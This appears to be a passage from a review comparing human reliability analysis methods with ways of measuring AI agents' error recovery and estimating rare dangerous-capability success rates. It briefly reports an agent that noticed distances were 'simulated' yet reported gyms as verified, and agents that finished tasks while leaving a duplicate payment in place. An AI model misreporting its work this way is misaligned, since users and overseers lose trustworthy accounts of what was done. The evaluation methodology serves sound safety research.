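Suppose an action requires an operator to turn a switch, which he forgets once in 100 times, and to judge a trend, which he gets wrong once in 200 times. With the correction rates in the table, the probability that he forgets the switch and the error goes uncorrected is 0.0027. For the trend it is 0.0043, so the trend contributes more to failure even though he gets it wrong less often. If the analyst applied the overall correction rate of 34 percent to both steps, the figures would be 0.0066 and 0.0033, and an engineer might improve the wrong step. The counts are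 too small to give precise rates, but the large differences between the rates make a single recovery factor for the whole action hard to defend.

People working alone on two simplified simulators corrected far fewer of their errors than some standard recovery factors assume. The cause-based decision tree method, for example, can multiply a human error probability by 0.1 if operators have a chance to review their own work, which assumes that they catch 90% of their errors. In *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) report that professional operators corrected 12 of 52 errors (23%) on the simpler simulator and 3 of 27 (11%) on the more complex one. Students corrected 6 of 68 (9%) and none of 82. The comparison is rough because these counts include errors for which an analyst might not have credited self-review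 at all. Park and colleagues consider the method's general approach reasonable but suggest that its multipliers may need adjusting.

They also compare analog and digital control rooms. The analog counts match those of Kim and colleagues once 12 actions that no procedure called for are excluded.

| Activity | Corrected, analog | Corrected, digital |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
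| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 1 |
| Planning and directing the response | 23 of 83 (28%) | 40 of 146 (27%) |
| Carrying out actions | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |

Overall, crews corrected 31 percent of errors in analog control rooms and 26 percent in digital ones. This small difference is the net result of two large ones in opposite directions. Park and colleagues suggest that large shared displays make it easier to recover missed information, while the extra work of finding and arranging screens may interfere with actions. They also conclude that errors of interpretation are the hardest to correct, which is plausible, but nine errors are too few to establish it.

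The recovery rate also depends on when an analyst starts counting. In the study by Kim and colleagues, crews made 22 of their 47 corrections before finishing the step in which the error occurred. An analyst who counted only the errors that remained at the end of a step would find 118 errors and 25 corrections, a recovery rate of 21 percent instead of 34. Either count is valid, but combining the lower error count with the higher recovery rate would count the early corrections twice.

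Many of the uncorrected errors may have had no effect on the plant, so none of these figures is the probability that a crew fails at a whole action. Kim and colleagues also had no data on corrections by a new shift or a technical support center, and such corrections could matter in a long accident.

### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how recovery affects a long agent run. At any moment the run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated at the next step with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. If c and x are the probabilities that the run is clean and contaminated after one step, then after the next step they are

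c′ = (1 − q)c + rx

x′ = qc + (1 − r − b)x

Wang and colleagues set q at 0.03 and b at 0.05. These values are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any agent. A run that starts clean then has the following chances:

| Recovery per step (r) | Errors eventually corrected, r/(r + b) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
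| 0.10 | 67% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of survival from about 0.1 to about 0.6, although the agent makes errors at the same rate. The series rule gives 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 0.05, in every row because it ignores r and counts the first error as failure. Halving the error rate q, with no recovery, would raise this imaginary agent's chance of survival to 0.31, the same as in the second row, where it eventually corrects half of its errors.

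The right column depends on the task. If a test checks only the final state, a run that is still contaminated at the end has failed, so the last column gives the success rate. The third column fits a task in which an error does harm at a particular moment, such as when a wrong payment goes out, and the agent can repair the error until then.

The model assumes that an agent is as likely to correct an error 50 steps after making it as one step after. It also treats every recovered run as completely clean and ignores the possibility that one error makes others more likely, which happened in the experiments with inserted errors. Using a single r for all errors has the same weakness as using a single recovery factor for an HFE.

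### Ninety-five runs that failed

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, taken from two public collections, in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote programs. A separate instance of the language model Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, any evidence against that error, and how the agents responded.

The errors entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the 88 runs from the larger collection. In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 percent). No response removed the error completely, although four removed part of it. Typically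 the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

No human readers have checked the annotation against the same records, and Wang and colleagues expect that such a check would change some labels. They did compare the error origins with the steps that people had earlier marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. The two need not match exactly, because a false assumption can enter a plan well before the step that acts on it.

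These results cannot give a recovery rate, because the sample contains only failed runs. Suppose two agents each make one serious error in each of 1,000 runs, and one corrects 900 of them while the other corrects 100. The first agent has 100 failed runs and the second has 900, but the share of errors corrected in both sets of failed runs is zero. The annotation rule also excludes errors that an agent fully corrects, because it labels only the error whose consequences reached the failure. Agents did correct some errors in this sample. In 11 runs, the human label was on an earlier step than Claude's, and most of those earlier steps were real errors that the agents later corrected.

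The 72 percent figure shows that many failures were avoidable with information already in the run. Finding out how often agents use such information would also require examining successful runs.

The sample also includes failures that began outside the agents. In 16 of the 29 annotated runs from one system, a content filter stopped the model, and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. Adding up the agents' own errors would leave out these failures, which a whole-trajectory count includes.

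### Recovery rates for agents

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,259 runs, both successful and failed, of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52 percent, without outside help. In one case an agent clicked the address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later.

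An agent counted as having recovered from an error if it removed the local problem, whether or not it completed the task. Agents recovered from 55 percent of errors on desktop tasks and 33 percent on web tasks, but the web records had no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to see. On the desktop tasks, the rate ranged from 46 to 66 percent across three models, and the model with the most errors recovered from the smallest share. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, or nearly a quarter, the agent gave no identifiable sign of having recognized the error, so a monitor that relied on such signs would miss them. The annotators may also have overlooked some errors that left no visible trace.

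Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, report much lower rates. Their benchmark, now called OS-RecoveryEval but cited in other papers as CUA-Recovery, starts from 619 failed runs by six models on long computer tasks. Human annotators found the decisive error in each run and repaired any unrelated earlier errors. The researchers then restored the computer to its state right after the decisive error, or up to 25 steps later, and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 completed the task from 22 percent of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 24 percent, while none of the three weakest models exceeded 5 percent.

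These rates are lower than Duan and colleagues' partly because the agent had to complete the whole task, and partly because it started from errors that the same model had already failed to correct once. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates how often an agent recovers from an average error.

When the models took over immediately, they recovered from 28 percent of execution slips, such as a wrong click, but from only 3 percent of all other errors. They never recovered unaided from a bad plan. A wrong click is usually visible on the next screen, but a bad plan can lead to many screens in a row that all look right.

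Recovery also became less likely as more steps passed after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 29 percent of errors immediately and from 19 percent after 15 steps. No model recovered after 25 steps, when the screenshot showing the error was no longer among the 20 that an agent could see. Recoveries were already rare at 20 steps, however. The published rates imply five out of 247 states at that point and none out of 180 at 25 steps. The earlier decline is still a reason to doubt the three-state model's assumption that r is constant.

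The three strongest models usually failed to recover from an error even when they were told which step was wrong. Their combined recovery rate rose from 18 to 24 percent when they were told that an earlier step was wrong, and to 37 percent when they were also told which one. An analyst who gives an agent credit for a monitor that detects errors therefore also needs to know how often the agent can repair those errors.

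Some errors cannot be repaired. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error of its own, and checked beforehand whether a fix existed. They demonstrated a fix in 57 situations, proved that none was possible in 15 and could not settle the other 57. They then had 12 models continue from these situations, in a total of 5,760 attempts. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent fixed the error, completed the task and, in customer-service tasks, told the user what had happened. The best model recovered completely in 16 percent of attempts without help and 27 percent with instructions for the repair. Most attempts continued another model's run, so the rates do not describe agents dealing only with their own mistakes.

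Agents often either fixed the error or completed the task, but not both. On 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 when it had repair instructions but never achieved a complete recovery. In a separate set of personal-app tasks, agents completed the task in 84 attempts but left the original error, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place in 40 of them. A whole-trajectory estimate based on the task's own test would count all 84 attempts as successes.

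## How well the methods predict human performance

The Ispra study compared analysts' estimates only with one another. A few other studies compared estimates with errors people made in a laboratory, a plant, an aircraft or a control-room simulator.

### A simulated workshop

In their 2008 review of tests of these methods, Boring and colleagues describe an experiment by Zimolong in which 48 people ran a simulated manufacturing process. The participants had to monitor tool wear and shut a machine down for maintenance before it failed. Zimolong varied whether good work earned money, whether participants had a second, urgent task, and how often the machines needed maintenance, giving twelve combinations.

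Participants failed to stop the machine in time at an overall rate of 0.029. SLIM gave 0.037, which is 28 percent too high. THERP gave 0.016 (45 percent too low) when Zimolong used a multiplier of two for the conditions, and 0.024 (17 percent too low) with a multiplier of three. Both methods were close, and neither was clearly better.

The twelve conditions were a harder test, and Zimolong could not apply THERP to them because its factors did not cover the ones he had varied. Judges ranked the conditions by difficulty, but their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real one, which could easily arise by chance with so few conditions. SLIM's overall figure was nearly right, but its weights were wrong. The judges who supplied them expected the second task to matter most, but money and the maintenance interval mattered more.

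Boring and colleagues doubt that the comparison was fair, because an expert applied THERP while the judges had no experience with SLIM or HRA. They also question what Zimolong counted as an error. Participants had some incentive to finish the part they were working on before stopping the machine, so some of the failures resulted from risks they took deliberately.

### Thirty tasks with known error rates

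Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI (Justification of Human Error Data Information), all widely used in the British nuclear industry. He took 30 tasks from CORE-DATA, a database of human errors. The error rates for 29 of them came from observations at plants or in simulators, and the rate for the other came from expert judgment. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the error probabilities.

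On average, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a paper that applies HEART to medication errors, reports that individual analysts ranged from 60 to 87 percent and that the best analyst using HEART reached 77 percent. The most accurate of the thirty analysts therefore used THERP or JHEDI, but came within a factor of ten on only about three more tasks than the best HEART analyst, which is too small a difference to favor either approach.

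A factor of ten in both directions is a generous margin. If the true rates were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.0001 and 0.1, someone who answered 0.003 for every task would be within a factor of ten about two thirds of the time. Of the 30 analysts, 23 produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates, which is better evidence for the methods because always giving the same answer would produce no correlation. However, the analysts judged their own accuracy poorly and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

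Of all these studies, Kirwan's has the best design for comparing a step-based method with a whole-action one. It used ten analysts per method, so one careless person could not decide the result. The methods performed about equally, but only on the kind of work where decomposition should do well. The tasks mostly involved carrying out maintenance, and Kirwan left out actions that required operators to reason about an unfamiliar situation, where advocates of rating the whole action expect their largest advantage.

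The inconsistencies he found match the complaints each side makes about the other. Analysts using THERP split the same task in different ways and had trouble with diagnosis. Those using HEART chose different task types for the same task and treated slips and deliberate rule violations inconsistently.

Maguire later tested HEART on aircrew tasks such as landing and hovering, and got estimates within a factor of ten of the rates in a US Army safety database. But crews seldom report errors that cause no incident, so Maguire had to adjust the recorded rates upward, which made the benchmark partly an estimate too.

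### Fourteen crews at Halden

The International HRA Empirical Study tested the methods on emergencies. It used data from 2006, when fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced four simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Two were steam generator tube ruptures, in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam system, and two were losses of feedwater, with one simple and one complex version of each type. The organizers defined nine HFEs for the ruptures and four for the losses of feedwater.

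Thirteen teams used thirteen methods between them to predict an HEP for each HFE, which conditions would help or hinder the crews, and what the crews would do. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, summarizes how the predictions compared with the crews' performance.

Fourteen crews are too few to check a small HEP by counting failures. If each crew has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, there is an 87 percent chance that all fourteen will succeed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, that rises to 99 percent. The organizers therefore also ranked the actions by difficulty, taking into account near misses and crews that struggled but finished in time. They settled the ranking before comparing it with the predictions.

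One clear finding was that analysts left out the thinking that crews at Halden still had to do after finding the right procedure. SPAR-H, ASEP and the combination of cause-based decision trees with THERP all let an analyst assume that the crew then only has to carry the procedure out. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) lists several issues in the crews' use of procedures, including the assessment of trends and steps whose literal meaning conflicted with their intention.

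Analysts who left this thinking out often missed important causes of difficulty and gave HEPs that were too low. This supports THERP's critics on emergencies, but it isn't an argument against splitting tasks into parts in general. Forester and colleagues recommend that SPAR-H analyses always include both diagnosis and action.

The methods that look for ways a crew could go wrong gave fuller accounts of what would happen. One was MERMOS, a French method in which analysts write stories of how the crew might fail and give each element a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9. The crews' behavior strongly supported these elements, especially for the more difficult actions. MERMOS's human error probabilities were mostly consistent with the data, but they differed too little between easy and hard actions.

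ATHEANA's team also described the accidents well in many cases, but most of its HEPs for the tube ruptures did not match the crews' performance. The team then learned how the Halden crews had done and recalibrated its judgments, and its HEPs for the losses of feedwater matched very closely. This is encouraging evidence that feedback helps experts, but the feedback also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ATHEANA. The study could not test the method's search for unusual versions of an accident, because the organizers had already chosen the versions.

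A team using Enhanced Bayesian THERP had nearly the opposite experience. The method starts from a probability based on the available time and adjusts it using experts' ratings of five conditions. Despite its name, it doesn't add up steps. For the tube ruptures, the team's HEPs were generally within the error limits of the data, but the team struggled to identify which conditions had caused the trouble. Analysts could use these HEPs in a risk model, but an engineer who relied on the team's explanation might fix the wrong thing.

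The study's results don't show whether step-based methods predict better than whole-action ones. Only SPAR-H had two teams, so a good result for any other method could be due to the method or to the people applying it. Some teams also departed from their methods. CREAM's analysts, for instance, kept every type of cognitive failure they had identified instead of choosing the dominant one, which may have raised their HEPs. THERP's list of steps was tested only as part of combinations, which either used something else for diagnosis or left diagnosis out.

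### Several teams for each method

Nine teams took part in a second study, at a US plant's training simulator, and most of the methods were used by more than one team. Two teams used ATHEANA, two SPAR-H, two ASEP, and two EPRI's combination of decision trees and time curves for diagnosis with THERP for execution. The ninth used a similar hybrid. Unlike the Halden teams, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the trainers.

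Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report how the plant's four crews performed on four actions:

| Accident | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and of seal water for the coolant pumps | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a tube rupture: action 1C | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| The same accident: action 1A | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
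| Tube rupture alone | 0 of 3 | Easy |

(The organizers set stricter criteria for some actions than a normal risk model would, so that they could see clearly who had failed. These are not the failure rates to expect in a real plant.)

Most methods ranked the actions in the right order, though a few reversed the two hardest. A random ordering of four actions is correct one time in 24, so the teams evidently could tell hard actions from easy ones. But many underestimated the chance of failure for the action that every crew failed. For the plain tube rupture, which all the teams recognized as the easiest, their HEPs varied widely, and a couple were far below the rest. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts disagree about how often a crew fails when conditions are good.

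Estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by about a factor of ten or less. ASEP, ATHEANA and EPRI's combination appeared more consistent than SPAR-H. How finely a method splits the action does not explain the difference in consistency, because ATHEANA leaves the action whole and EPRI's combination splits it into steps. Each method had only two or three teams, so the order could easily change in another study.

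Similar totals could also hide disagreement and make a method look more reliable than it was. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), the full report, found that teams with matching HEPs sometimes gave significantly different reasons for them, or divided them differently between diagnosis and execution. Suppose one team gets 0.05 by adding 0.04 for diagnosis to 0.01 for execution, and another adds 0.01 for diagnosis to 0.04 for execution. The risk model is unaffected, but the first team would improve the displays and the second would improve the switches.

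Several teams had used the same method, so the organizers could trace many of the disagreements to the methods or to the analysts. Most methods gave little guidance on how to split a task, so analysts grouped the steps differently and then made different assumptions about dependence. Some analysts gave no credit for recovery because they preferred a pessimistic figure. Teams also took different impressions from their interviews with the trainers. As at Ispra, small differences in estimated times could change an HEP greatly.

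The HEPs generally varied less than in the Halden study and seemed more accurate. The plant visits and the teams' familiarity with American crews may have helped. Some analysts had also taken part in the earlier study, and most of the others knew its results. The study's design cannot separate these explanations, but none of them has much to do with whether a method splits the action into steps.

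### What a change of method does to a plant's risk

In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025), safety analysts at the Gösgen nuclear plant, re-estimated the probability of diagnosis failure for 25 operator actions in the plant's risk model. The model had used THERP for both diagnosis and execution. They kept THERP's execution figures but took the diagnosis figures from HCR/ORE, and the estimated frequency of core damage fell by about 33 percent.

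The individual HEPs moved in both directions. Two fell from 0.014 to 0.0034, while others rose from 0.047 to 0.32 and from 0.0045 to 0.053. The average of the 25 HEPs rose from 0.011 to 0.029, even though the plant as a whole appeared safer. The actions whose HEPs fell must therefore have contributed more to the risk of core damage than those whose HEPs rose. An analyst who compared the two methods only by their average HEP would have wrongly concluded that the plant appeared less safe.

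The results depended heavily on judgments about the crew. For the action with the largest proportional rise, Kancev and Hausherr lengthened the median response time from 60 to 111 minutes to allow for stress and for controls and displays they rated as no better than sufficient.

Kancev and Hausherr describe their analysis as relatively rough, and some of the printed percentages do not match the HEPs beside them. One action is listed as a 56 percent decrease, although its HEP rises from 0.0052 to 0.0053. The study also provides no evidence for or against decomposition, because THERP and HCR/ORE both estimate diagnosis as a whole from the time available. Kancev and Hausherr did not compare either set of HEPs with the performance of real crews, so the study cannot establish which figure for core damage is closer to the truth.

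### How good are experts at judging probabilities?

Most of these methods take some of their numbers from expert judgment. The NRC paid for several studies of such judgment in the early 1980s. *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982) reviewed how well experts in other fields estimate probabilities and found large differences.

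Weather forecasters were very well calibrated. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. In two studies, forecasters deviated from this ideal by only about three or four percentage points on average. Bankers and stock analysts often did no better than somebody who gave every outcome the same probability, though stock prices may be close to unpredictable for anyone. Doctors were in between. They estimated the chance of a skull fracture well but tended to overestimate the probability of severe outcomes.

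Forecasters make predictions every day, soon find out whether they were right, and may be promoted partly for their accuracy. When they judged quantities they did not routinely forecast, they did about as well as other experts. This is a concern for HRA, because an expert who estimates how often crews fail in a rare accident may never learn the true rate. Stillwell and colleagues also note that when studies found experts better than novices, the important difference was knowledge of statistics rather than of the subject. They suggest giving people who know nuclear plants some training in probability.

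Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, tried two techniques on 35 tasks at boiling-water reactors. In direct estimation, experts wrote down a probability of error for each task. In paired comparison, they said which of two tasks was more prone to error. Analysts turned these comparisons into a scale, then used a few tasks with assumed probabilities to convert it into human error probabilities, much as SLIM does with its reference tasks.

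The experts' judgments were consistent, and the estimates from different sources agreed fairly well. Direct estimation was easier and seemed to give better results, so the more elaborate procedure was not worth the extra work. But Comer and colleagues had no record of how often people made these errors. Agreement among experts shows that they share a view of the tasks, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

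### Are parts easier to judge than wholes?

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some people got a version with several major branches removed. They should have added the full probability of those branches to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People also judged a cause more common when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one.

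The first result is a problem for decomposition. An analyst who forgets to list misdiagnosis is unlikely to assign enough probability to "other" to cover it. Judging the whole action directly doesn't remove the problem, because the expert may also fail to think of misdiagnosis.

Later work confirmed that the description affects the estimate, but showed that more detail does not always raise it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people usually give a whole category a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming unlikely examples of a category could lower its judged probability. Neither finding establishes whether the estimate for the whole or the sum of the parts is more accurate.

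In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) treated the question as one about random error. They considered an expert who judges how likely each of several background situations is and how likely the event is in each, then combines the answers into a weighted average. ATHEANA combines its contexts in the same way. Random errors in the separate judgments can partly cancel out, so the average can be more reliable than a single direct judgment.

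For example, suppose an action occurs in two equally likely situations, and an expert's estimate of the HEP is typically off by 0.02, whether for one situation or for the action overall. If the errors are independent, the average of the two estimates is typically off by only 0.014. If the expert makes the same error in both, splitting gains nothing. If the situations are so unfamiliar that each estimate is typically off by 0.04, the average is typically off by 0.028 even with independent errors, which is worse than judging the whole action directly. Splitting therefore helps when the expert knows the parts at least about as well as the whole.

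The same reasoning applies to the steps of an action, although the series and parallel rules differ in an important way. Suppose the series rule applies, so that any of nine equally likely errors makes the action fail, and the expert's estimate for each is typically off by 60 percent. When the analyst adds up the nine small HEPs, independent estimation errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by 20 percent. A bias does not cancel, so an expert who puts every HEP at half its true value will also put the total at half its true value.

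Under the parallel rule, multiplying the estimates compounds any bias they share. If a crew has three independent chances to catch a mistake, and the expert's estimate of the probability of missing each one is half the true value, the estimated probability of missing all three is an eighth of the true value. An analyst can therefore tolerate some optimism when listing the ways an action can fail, but the same optimism causes a much larger error when the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each chance of recovery is missed.

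## How much data each estimate needs

An evaluator who can rerun an agent needs less of this expert judgment, but complete runs can be slow and expensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful attack on a simulated company network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The evaluator therefore must choose whether to spend the budget on whole tasks or on parts of them.

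### When failure is rare and every step must succeed

Suppose that an agent completes a 20-step task 150 times without a failure. If it fails at a rate of f per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)¹⁵⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on f is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 0.0198

or about 2 percent. A good approximation is the "rule of three": after n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests for harmful output. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts has a 73 percent chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a single harmful answer. Lowering that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 prompts.

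If the evaluator counts steps instead, the same runs contain 3,000 clean steps, and the bound is 0.1 percent per step. The series rule then gives, for the run,

1 − (0.05^(1/3000))²⁰ = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 0.0198

This is the same answer, because 20/3,000 is 1/150. Splitting gains nothing, and it adds the assumption that the 3,000 steps are independent trials with the same error rate. Bounding each of the 20 steps separately would be worse, because each has only 150 trials and a bound of 2 percent, and combining 20 such bounds gives 33 percent.

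Splitting a task into steps helps if the evaluator can use data from other tasks, as Bell and Swain did for reading meters. With another 30,000 steps of the same kinds and no failures, the bound per run falls to 0.18 percent. But the added data must cover every step. If they cover only 19 of the 20 steps, and the remaining step has only its own 150 trials, the bound stays at 2 percent because all the remaining risk could lie in that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result by Bishop and Povyakalo that, when a system fails if any part fails, the bound depends on the least-tested part.

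Pooling can also make data look more plentiful than they are. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran tests on programs that coding agents had written, and every program kept its original verdict. For one group of programs, drawn from 25 tasks, the upper bound on the rejection rate was 4.95 percent if the programs were independent. If only the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection was 11.29 percent.

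Published results of zero successes can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how AI companies report zero or near-zero success on dangerous tasks. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each, while a Google report allowed between 5 and 30. If an agent fails all 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, applying the rule of three to the 300 failures gives a success rate of at most 1 percent per attempt. The share of similar tasks it could solve within 30 attempts might still be as high as 26 percent.

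### When success is rare

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities often wants to know how likely an agent is to complete something it almost never completes. Suppose that the true success rate p is 0.1 percent. In n = 300 complete runs there is a 74 percent chance of seeing no success at all. The relative standard error, which is the typical error as a share of the true value, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) = √(0.999/0.3) = 1.8

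Now suppose that the task has three milestones, and that the agent passes each one time in ten once it has passed those before. The evaluator runs it 100 times from the start of each. The squared relative error of each pass rate is 0.9/(100 × 0.1) = 0.09. For the product of three independent estimates it is

(1 + 0.09)³ − 1 = 0.295

so the relative error is √0.295, or 0.54. Complete runs would need about 3,400 attempts to do as well.

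The gain comes from replacing one very rare event with three fairly common ones, and it disappears when success is common. If the agent passes each milestone 90 percent of the time, 300 complete runs have a relative error of 3.5 percent, and 100 runs per milestone have one of 5.8 percent. (If a complete run costs three times as much as a partial one, the two methods are about equally good for the money.)

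The product is right on average only if every successful run passes all the milestones in order. If another 0.2 percent of runs succeed by a different route, the true rate is 0.3 percent, but the product still gives 0.1 percent.

The starting states must also be ones the agent reaches by itself, in the same proportions. Suppose half of the runs that pass a milestone leave tidy files and the other half leave a mess. The agent passes the next milestone 19 percent of the time from tidy files and 1 percent of the time from a mess, which averages to 10 percent. An evaluator who starts every run from a tidy, human-written solution would measure 19 percent instead. Starting from the agent's own states removes this bias but reduces precision somewhat, because only about ten of the first 100 runs pass and can supply starting states. With this mix at both later milestones, the relative error would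 rise from 0.54 to about 0.7.

Finally, the agent has to continue as it would have in an uninterrupted run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) arranges this by giving the agent the recorded messages with nothing added, along with its remaining budget, and letting it continue with fresh randomness. As a check, the study compares runs restarted from the beginning with ordinary ones.

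### The milestone method and its test

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in 2024 to measure dangerous capabilities. For each milestone, they ran an agent ten times from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones were already complete. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 runs. The researchers calculated from these results that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 attempts.

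That conclusion is strong almost entirely because the pass rates are multiplied together. Forty failed complete runs would show, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the success rate is at most 8.8 percent. In their reanalysis, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that ten failures at each of four milestones limit the product of the pass rates to at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. The second bound is nearly 1,500 times lower for the same number of failures. It holds only if the limits on pass rates measured from prepared states also apply in real use, whatever has happened earlier, and the 40 failures do not test that assumption.

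Multiplying milestone pass rates to estimate overall success assumes that the milestones are independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which they are completely dependent. If an agent passes both of two milestones 10 percent of the time and neither otherwise, multiplying the pass rates gives 1 percent, when the actual rate of passing both is 10 percent.

Even if the assumption holds, the risk over many attempts depends on how much progress each failure erases. For the "Implement paper" data, they calculate that if each failure sends an agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 tries at a milestone before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it could make only ten.

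Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method against complete runs. They used ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as debugging a program or following puzzles from one folder to the next. On each task they ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone. Each run from a later milestone continued a randomly chosen run that had passed the one before, so human-written starting states could not bias the result. They scored the complete runs in two ways, shown here for five of the tasks:

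| Task | Milestone estimate | Complete runs with every milestone correct | Complete runs with the final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging a program | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Puzzles in folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% |

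The milestone estimate was close to the rate at which agents got every milestone right in order. Only one task's rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 percent interval. When only the final answer counted, the rates for seven tasks fell outside, and the estimate was too low for all seven. For a dangerous task, an estimate that is too low would understate the danger. Two of the seven rates were less than two percentage points above the interval, which could be chance. In the other five tasks, many agents reached the right answer after missing a milestone, much as agents in APIFlow-Bench passed long chains without carrying out every subtask.

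Højmark and colleagues also prove that multiplying the milestone pass rates gives an estimate with no more variance than counting complete runs. The proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact formula gives the same result. However, the proof compares N complete runs with N runs for *each* milestone, so it does not show that multiplying pass rates is better for the same total number of runs.

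Their experiment provides little evidence about very rare success, which the method was meant to estimate. Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 20 percent or more even when every milestone had to be right. On the tenth, modifying a script, one run in 100 succeeded, too few successes to tell whether the estimate of 0.1 percent was wrong.

Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method when the agent never passed some milestone in a task. An expert goes down a list of the agent's possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first useful one. If it is number i on the list, the estimated chance of success is divided by i(i + 1), so even picking the top action halves the estimate. The agent completed the doubling task, which has eight milestones, 96 percent of the time, but this method gave an estimate of 0.4 percent, the result of eight halvings.

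### Rare-event sampling since then

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators use established methods for simulating rare events, and researchers have since applied several to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) still multiply conditional probabilities, but each stage is a higher level of a score instead of a milestone in a task. The first paper targets outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

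*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method that Højmark and colleagues had recommended. The model starts, say, 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. At intervals, the software groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare output. It copies responses in small groups and drops some in crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if two of the 100 look promising, the software might replace them with 50 copies that weigh 0.0004 each, which keeps their combined weight at 0.02. The estimated probability of the rare output is the total weight of the finished responses that contain it.

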